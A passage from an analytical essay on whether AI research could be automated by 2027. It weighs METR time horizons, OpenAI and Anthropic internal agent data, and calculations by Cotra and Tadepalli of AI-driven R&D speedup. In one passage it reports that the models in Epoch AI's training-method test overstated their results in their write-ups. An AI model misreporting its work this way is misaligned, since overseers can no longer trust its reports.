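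Nguyen and Fithian examined a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, they estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, then compared that with its human time. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain on the plot.

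Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method, and it moved the horizons of some older models outside METR's confidence intervals. But they did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' abilities without converting them into human time, the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's. This suggests that AI has improved steadily but that hours are an unreliable unit for measuring the improvement.

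The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on whether the stretch from 40 to 2,000 hours resembles the flat part of the curve or the steep part. Almost no one has tested AI on tasks that long, so the straight line on METR's plot is only a guess there. Progress could be faster than the line if very long tasks mostly require the same skills as shorter ones, or slower if they require something that shorter tasks don't.

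A good theory of why models fail at long tasks would help to settle this. The simplest is that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its 80% horizon would then be log(0.8) / log(0.5), or about a third, of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but in April 2026 no model had an 80% horizon above an hour and a half. Tasks of the same length must differ greatly in difficulty, which makes it harder to infer what happens within one task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tried to estimate how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on, using about 65,000 runs from two releases of METR's data. This required strong assumptions, including that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

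### Exponential or faster

*AI 2027* expected the trend to keep speeding up. Suppose each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time that the previous one took. If the first takes D months, then n doublings take:

months = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, infinitely many doublings take D / (1 − r) in total, so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. Starting from 40 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work year in March 2028 and becomes infinite in late 2029. If each takes 20% less time, it reaches a work year in December 2027 and becomes infinite in May 2028.

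METR requires the same success rate, 50% or 80%, at every task length, even though people also fail more often at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that we should instead compare a model's success rate with people's at each length. An AI that outperforms people at every length would then have an infinite horizon. By this measure, the horizon grew faster than the 6.8-month doubling that METR's 50% standard gave for the same period, and AI would reach human level in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty.

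This is a fair objection to a fixed success rate, but it depends on some of METR's weakest data. METR plays down its figures on human reliability because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. If many of them gave up on an eight-hour task for that reason, the figures will understate how reliable people are and make AI seem closer to matching them.

Doubling times were clearly shorter after 2024 than before, which could be the start of a continuous acceleration or a single change of pace. Companies moved a lot of computing power into reinforcement learning in those years, a shift they cannot repeat once it takes up a large share of their spending. METR's latest estimate fits a single change better. If each doubling since 2024 had been 10% or 20% shorter than the last, the doubling time should now be well below 89 days, and METR estimates about 110. The comparison is rough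 because the new estimate is based on different tasks, but METR's data do not yet show the continued acceleration that AI would need to complete tasks of a work year by 2027.

### No agreed finish line

Even a perfect extrapolation would not give a date for automated AI research, because nobody knows what horizon it requires, and a work year is just a round number. On the fast trend, raising the target tenfold delays the date by 12 months, so requiring an AI to handle ten-year projects would move the date from July 2028 to July 2029.

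Cotra suggests that the target could also be much lower. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces already. Many large software projects, she writes, may just be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were completely true, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. On the fast trend, the 80% horizon would reach 80 hours around October 2027.

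Cotra doubts this would fully work. Workers benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a list of tickets can't capture, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient, and can keep far more detailed records than any human team would. She also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which might reflect their difficulty better than the number of hours one person would need.

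A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and concluded that such horizons summarize a particular benchmark and change with the people and tasks chosen for comparison. In some areas the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian recount that human time was a poor predictor of AI success when METR tried the method on tasks about understanding videos, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that horizons estimated from the companies' internal tasks are far shorter than the extrapolated ones. Forecasters who use time horizons in their models have to decide for themselves what horizon length counts as the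 end point, and that choice can matter as much as the trend.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's suite mostly contains tasks that a program can score, and companies can use the same kind of scoring to train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm. A long horizon on coding tasks is therefore better evidence that an AC is near than that a SAR is near, since a SAR also needs research taste.

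METR has started to test this gap. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and LMCA, a benchmark of conceptual reasoning. Both served as supporting evidence, and METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

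The November update included more tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. This is a small piece of real AI research, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments, which have no answer key, so a grader has to judge whether each argument is coherent. The models did worse than people.

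Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. But METR also graded the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true, since a design that barely passes may still not be worth using. For a forecast about 2027, a year's improvement at a task that requires some research taste matters more than whether the designs are useful yet.

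Two verbal grades a year apart cannot show how fast such judgment is improving, though. If it stays a year or two behind coding ability, automated research would arrive that much later than the coding trend implies. If it improves at its own slower rate, the coding trend cannot be used to date automated research. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

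## Compare benchmark scores with real research work

AI's most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. On 18 October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, which mathematicians did not settle in three dimensions until 2025.

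A system that can do this may not be ready to take over AI research. In the same October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

### Why mathematics came first

A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The local smoothing proof was in Lean one day after the models found it. Reinforcement learning works best with feedback this quick and definite.

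A high failure rate also matters less when results are easy to check. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that it made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. A company can discard failed proofs, but failing at 91% of assigned projects would be a serious problem for a researcher.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a good idea on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a proof checker can pick out the success, the model looks very capable. Without a checker, someone has to evaluate all 50 proposals to find the good ones, of which there are two or three on average.

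Even mathematicians had to do some of this checking in October. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the company revised fourteen others the same day and made more corrections later that month. It suggests that a surge of AI-generated AI research could bring a similar burden of checking.

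AI research is partly like mathematics because some results are easy to check, such as whether pretraining loss went down. But testing an idea at full scale can take a training run of several months, and an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. A full-scale run gives the company a clear answer, but it takes too many resources to repeat 4,000 times.

### Inventing a training method

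In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could produce a useful idea of this kind. It challenged two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had made training 20% cheaper, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have made it 3% cheaper.

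Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. This matters for the scenario in *AI 2027*, where hundreds of thousands of copies do research at once. A company that could not trust its agents' reports would have to rerun promising experiments, using computing power and human attention that were already scarce.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, but both already had information about the human method, so the test could no longer show whether they would have invented it. They did better than the first two models but did not fully solve the task.

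Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions from other researchers' unpublished work, so the agents could not have read the answers, and asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected both results.

Those agents were much closer to the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone than to its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. They could build and run the experiments, but people who knew the subject did not accept their output. The evidence is thin, because the two studies covered only one training method and two research questions, and companies have released stronger models since. Neither study shows a trend, because nobody has yet repeated it with newer models that had not seen the answers.

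### Code that a maintainer would accept

The same gap appears in programming, in a milder form. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which *AI 2027*'s forecast missed most clearly, counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

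Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, released *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. The benchmark uses a stricter standard, which is whether the person who maintains the project would merge the change. Maintainers consider whether the code works, but also whether it is clear, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. Maintainers reject changes from people too, so people would presumably also score below 100%, but a company could hardly leave its code to an agent that fails this test about half the time.

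The best models also make occasional mistakes on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) out of 544 such questions, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model performs at its best and hide how it performs at its worst.

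Small error rates compound over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeded 97% of the time, independently, and every mistake were fatal, the whole task would succeed only 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of the time. Real agents do better than this because they correct many of their mistakes. The exam is also weaker evidence about research than about other work, since errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers and most AI research consists of text and code.

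### What happens inside OpenAI

The largest body of evidence on real research comes from OpenAI, which measured how its own staff use coding agents. It published the first results in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a sequel on 18 November. OpenAI calculates success rates using an AI classifier that estimates how long each task would take a person and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. The September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

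EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The averages also combine very different kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. OpenAI's engineers therefore still have a lot of work to do, and the agents fall short of an AC.

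Agents can be useful on tasks they cannot finish alone. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. This helps explain how the company could announce in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so an agent can meet it even if it usually fails at one-day tasks when working alone.

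People also still make most of the decisions. OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Fewer people now come to the office hours that some teams set up for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them.

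The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. OpenAI itself concluded that "humans are still central to AI development", which Udinmwen (2026) quoted in a TechRadar headline.

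Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, weighting tasks by how long they take people. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The estimate depends partly on ratings that Claude produced and doesn't show how often Claude fails, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

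### Naam's ratios

In a November essay, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, to argue that benchmarks badly mislead forecasters. Naam is a novelist and futurist who foresaw the rise of cheap solar power and batteries unusually early. In September, he had expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). The November essay compares time horizons at an 80% success rate.

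He took a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted it into the time horizon that METR's benchmark would be expected to show, and divided the result by the horizon inside the company:

ratio = horizon estimated from benchmarks / horizon on the company's own tasks

For example, he estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Dividing by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam made the comparison in three ways:

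| Benchmark or forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest test of whether benchmarks exaggerate, because it compares each company's models with themselves. The last row also includes the difference between the models that OpenAI or Google used and the best model anywhere, which appears to account for roughly a factor of four.

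Naam also says the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If so, the long benchmark horizons are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

### The same data at 50% and 80%

The choice of an 80% success rate matters a lot here. OpenAI's two bands of task length are just enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve for each month. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these horizons:

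| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are crude estimates, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But the estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and the slow growth agrees with his finding. At 50%, the same agents improved nearly four times as fast on the same tasks, with a doubling time not much longer than the 3.6 months METR estimates for its benchmark.

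The two rates differ because the October curve is flatter. Agents improved greatly on long tasks, but the curve suggests that they barely improved on short ones. When a current agent fails a ten-minute task, it is probably because the instructions were unclear, the agent lacked access to something or the researcher wanted something other than what they asked for. The task's length is seldom the reason, so these failures can keep the 80% horizon short even as agents learn to do much longer work.

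Naam is therefore right that agents are unreliable in practice, and that a 40-hour horizon on METR's plot does not mean an agent will do a week of real research. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is weaker evidence that AI's abilities are improving slowly.

### Three replies

Naam's essay lists three objections from critics: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and the companies' data may include impossible tasks.

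The first objection is serious because converting index scores into time horizons magnifies small errors. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year while time horizons have grown about tenfold, so each point corresponds to about 18% more time. An error of five points would more than double the estimated horizon. METR's own measurements also suggest a lower figure than 26.7 hours. Its 80% horizon for the preview of Claude Mythos was 3.1 hours on 8 May. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by 1 September, a quarter of Naam's estimate. But 6.4 hours is still 32 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a better conversion would shrink the largest ratios and leave a wide gap.

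The second objection is that OpenAI and Google may no longer represent the best AI. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread on LessWrong, gives some support for this. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast on the index in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting rate, so Anthropic is now improving faster and has taken the lead. If its agents are also more reliable on real work, AI research could be automated there first.

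However, Anthropic's lead cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark estimates. To show that its models do better in practice, Anthropic would have to publish success rates like OpenAI's. Naam complains that Anthropic has not done so, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's report on the company. He calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

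The third objection is that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's suite, so those tasks are known to be possible. But in real work, a researcher might ask an agent to make a bad idea improve a model. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

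If exactly a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the possible ones would be 0.46 / 0.8, or 57.5%, and 0.35 / 0.8, or about 44%. The same rough curve would then give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. That is a large change, but it is less than threefold, and the gap is more than thirtyfold.

The two datasets also measure human time differently. METR mostly times engineers as they do the task, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would need. An engineer new to a codebase might spend a day on a repair that the colleague who wrote the code could make in an hour. If the classifier estimates the colleague's time, a one-hour task in OpenAI's data is harder than a one-hour task in METR's, and part of the gap comes from how time is measured. Together, these differences could explain much of the ratio, though probably not all of it.

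### Researchers change what they delegate

In OpenAI's data, researchers chose which tasks to give the models, and their choices changed as the models improved. OpenAI warned that, for this reason, its figures do not isolate changes in the models' ability.

If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work, success rates will understate the improvement. Here is an invented example:

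| | March: share of tasks | March: success | October: share of tasks | October: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 80% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Difficult tasks | 20% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 45% |

The agents in the example improved at both kinds of task, yet their overall success rate fell because they were given more of the harder kind. People have also become more ambitious in the tasks they give real agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, which removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still have been harder than a three-hour task in March.

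Researchers also learn what agents are good at, which has the opposite effect and raises the overall success rate. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring requests and 25% of requests for serving code, so a team that split its requests equally between the two would see 52% succeed. If three-quarters of its requests were for monitoring, about 66% would succeed with the same agents. OpenAI reported that monitoring was among the categories that had grown most by August, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% probably came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

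The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. A company could find out by giving each new model the same sample of old requests. This would test the models on messy, real work without changes in how people delegate affecting the results.

### How quickly the gaps are closing

The clearest progress has been on tasks that take a person between two hours and a working day. The odds of success (successes per failure) on OpenAI's shorter tasks rose 2.9-fold between March and October, and the odds on the longer ones rose 3.6-fold. If both kept rising at the same rates, agents would succeed at 80% of each by about September 2027. This projection implies much faster progress than the 19-month doubling time for the 80% horizon, although both come from the same four percentages. The faster projection assumes that better models will overcome the remaining failures as they did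 the earlier ones. If many of those failures come from impossible or badly described tasks, progress will stall before agents reach 80%.

Even an 80% success rate on day-long tasks would fall short of what the 2027 forecasts need, because people would still have to find the failures. The monitoring and coding in OpenAI's data are also only part of research. Anthropic's figures suggest that supervised work by agents can spread very quickly, from under 1% to 26% of the company's research and development in six months, but they don't show how soon the supervision could end.

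The evidence on research ideas is much weaker. OpenAI researchers gave Codex some credit for GPT-6.2 Astra that they had not given it for GPT-6 Astra, and METR now rates model-designed evaluations as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year ago. Both changes suggest improvement, but neither measures how fast it is happening. A better measure would be to repeat Epoch AI's test on a newly invented training method before any model has had access to a description of it. A rise from 15% of the human gain to nearly 100% would be strong evidence that AI research could become automated in 2027, while another score of 15% would make that hard to believe.

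## Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. If it helps an AI company's staff write code, run experiments and find mistakes faster, the company's models should improve faster too. On 5 November 2026, METR published an attempt to measure this effect inside Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

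### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free tokens, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's access was unusually deep, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

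METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate is uncertain and would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

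The figure varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. Including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would hide some of Anthropic's real gain.

The use of Anthropic's own models, including unreleased ones, also affects the estimate. With only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. But a one-time jump combined with faster progress also fits. When dprkay (2026), in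 *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend, the new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The distinction between a jump and a faster trend matters for forecasting because a jump from one unusually large model doesn't repeat every few months.

### How much of it is due to AI

A company's progress can also double for reasons other than automated research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the public index in 2024, when AI could do very little research. METR accepts that non-AI factors probably influenced Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

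METR could not publish its reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year also rests largely on material that outsiders can't see.

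Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration. Neither did Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So it is unlikely that METR simply found what it expected to find. On the other hand, METR depends on companies' goodwill for access, and admits that it could lose some by criticising redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

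Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's public statements understated the speedup. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

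The factor of two is Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the documents for its stock market launch, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say for certain whether the company has reached two, and the policy may require more precision than the measurements allow.

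### Cotra's calculation

If overall progress has doubled, people's work must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra estimates how much in three steps.

The first step is to separate effective compute into its two parts, algorithms and training compute. If algorithms provided half of past progress and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If algorithms provided two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

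The second step asks how much extra labour this takes. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra combines the two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

speed of algorithmic progress = k × L^α × C^(1−α)

L is the amount of research labour, from people and AI together. C is the compute available for experiments, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with compute. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so α is ½. If C follows its previous trend, quadrupling the labour only doubles the speed, because 4^½ = 2. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

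The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones faster, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose a company's combined labour and compute used to double every year, and this was just enough to keep progress steady. With algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast, the combination would have to grow 2^2.5-fold, or about 5.7-fold, a year. Hiring and new chips still provide a doubling, so AI has to supply the remaining 2.8-fold, which is about 1.3-fold every three months. Because labour is only half of the combination, the uplift to labour must grow 1.3²-fold, or about 1.7-fold, over the same three months. The required uplift therefore rises from 6.25 (2.5²) on the first day to about 10.5 three months later.

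Cotra estimates a labour uplift of roughly 10, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. An uplift of 10 would mean that each researcher thinks, reads, types and does everything else ten times faster. That would be a bigger gain than giving each researcher ten assistants, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. But the estimate fits informal polls on the chat program Slack, in which the company's staff reported their own speedup as about 12 in October.

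Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure. If AI has made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms are improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which would take 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

### The compute for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. His main objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) concerns the C in the formula. Cotra's calculation assumes that the compute used for experiments stayed on its trend, but METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used to train models.

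Tadepalli thinks this very unlikely. When researchers become more productive, each of them can make use of more experiments, so a sensible company gives them more compute. He uses a version of the formula from Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes out:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes algorithms improve 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast. That makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI doesn't help the researchers.

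The table applies the same formula to three of METR's estimates, assuming that algorithms provide two-thirds of progress. It gives the labour uplift that would produce each pace, excluding the extra uplift needed as ideas get harder to find.

| Overall pace | Uplift needed if experiment compute stayed on trend | Uplift needed if experiment compute was twice the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
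| 1.9 (Anthropic alone) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 10.8 | 6.1 |

A twofold change in one unpublished number can therefore nearly halve the uplift. In his second post, on 28 November, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

He has a good argument that experiment compute should have grown faster than before, but no direct evidence that it did. Anthropic's total spending on compute was already growing about fourfold a year. Unless that growth has sped up, experiment compute could have outpaced its earlier trend only if Anthropic moved compute to experiments from training or serving customers. This is quite possible, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed, which may have left more compute for experiments.

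Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But the distinction between added labour and added compute still matters for forecasts about 2027. Copies of a better model can supply more labour immediately, while more experiments need more chips, and a company can move most of its chips from other uses to research only once.

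### What would researchers give up for AI?

Tadepalli also doubts that the uplift could be anywhere near 10. His earlier explainer of the METR report showed that an uplift of 7 would be enough for AI to multiply the overall pace by about 1.6. He later worked out that, for that to be true, a researcher would have to believe Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier AI models.

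The figure for compute follows from Greenblatt's formula. Removing a sevenfold uplift slows progress by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9. A company would have to cut its compute by a factor of 2.9^(1/0.45), or about 11, to slow progress as much, which is a loss of 91%. The figure for staff matches the assumption that extra people add much less than extra speed. If the benefit of headcount grows only with its square root, a sevenfold speedup is worth 49 times as many people, so losing it is like losing 48 of every 49 staff, or 98%.

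Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. But 98% sounds absurd partly because it comes from assuming that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. On that assumption, a team of 49 produces only seven times as much as one person, so losing most of a large team hurts less than it seems. Losing 91% of compute is a better test because it doesn't rely on that assumption.

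OpenAI asked its own researchers such a question for its November report. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, the two answers imply uplifts of 1.34 and 1.29. Their close agreement is reassuring because the researchers were considering two different sacrifices. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of about 1.3 raises the overall pace by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

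OpenAI's question compared against using GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so 1.3 is the gain from about a year of better models, not the total speedup from AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be nearly 2. The 1.3 is closer to the figure needed to explain why progress sped up after October 2025, because GPT-5.2 came out around the end of METR's baseline period.

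A more serious problem is that the answers come from OpenAI, and nobody has published answers to the same question from Anthropic's researchers. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, and Anthropic's may be better.

### Google DeepMind catches up

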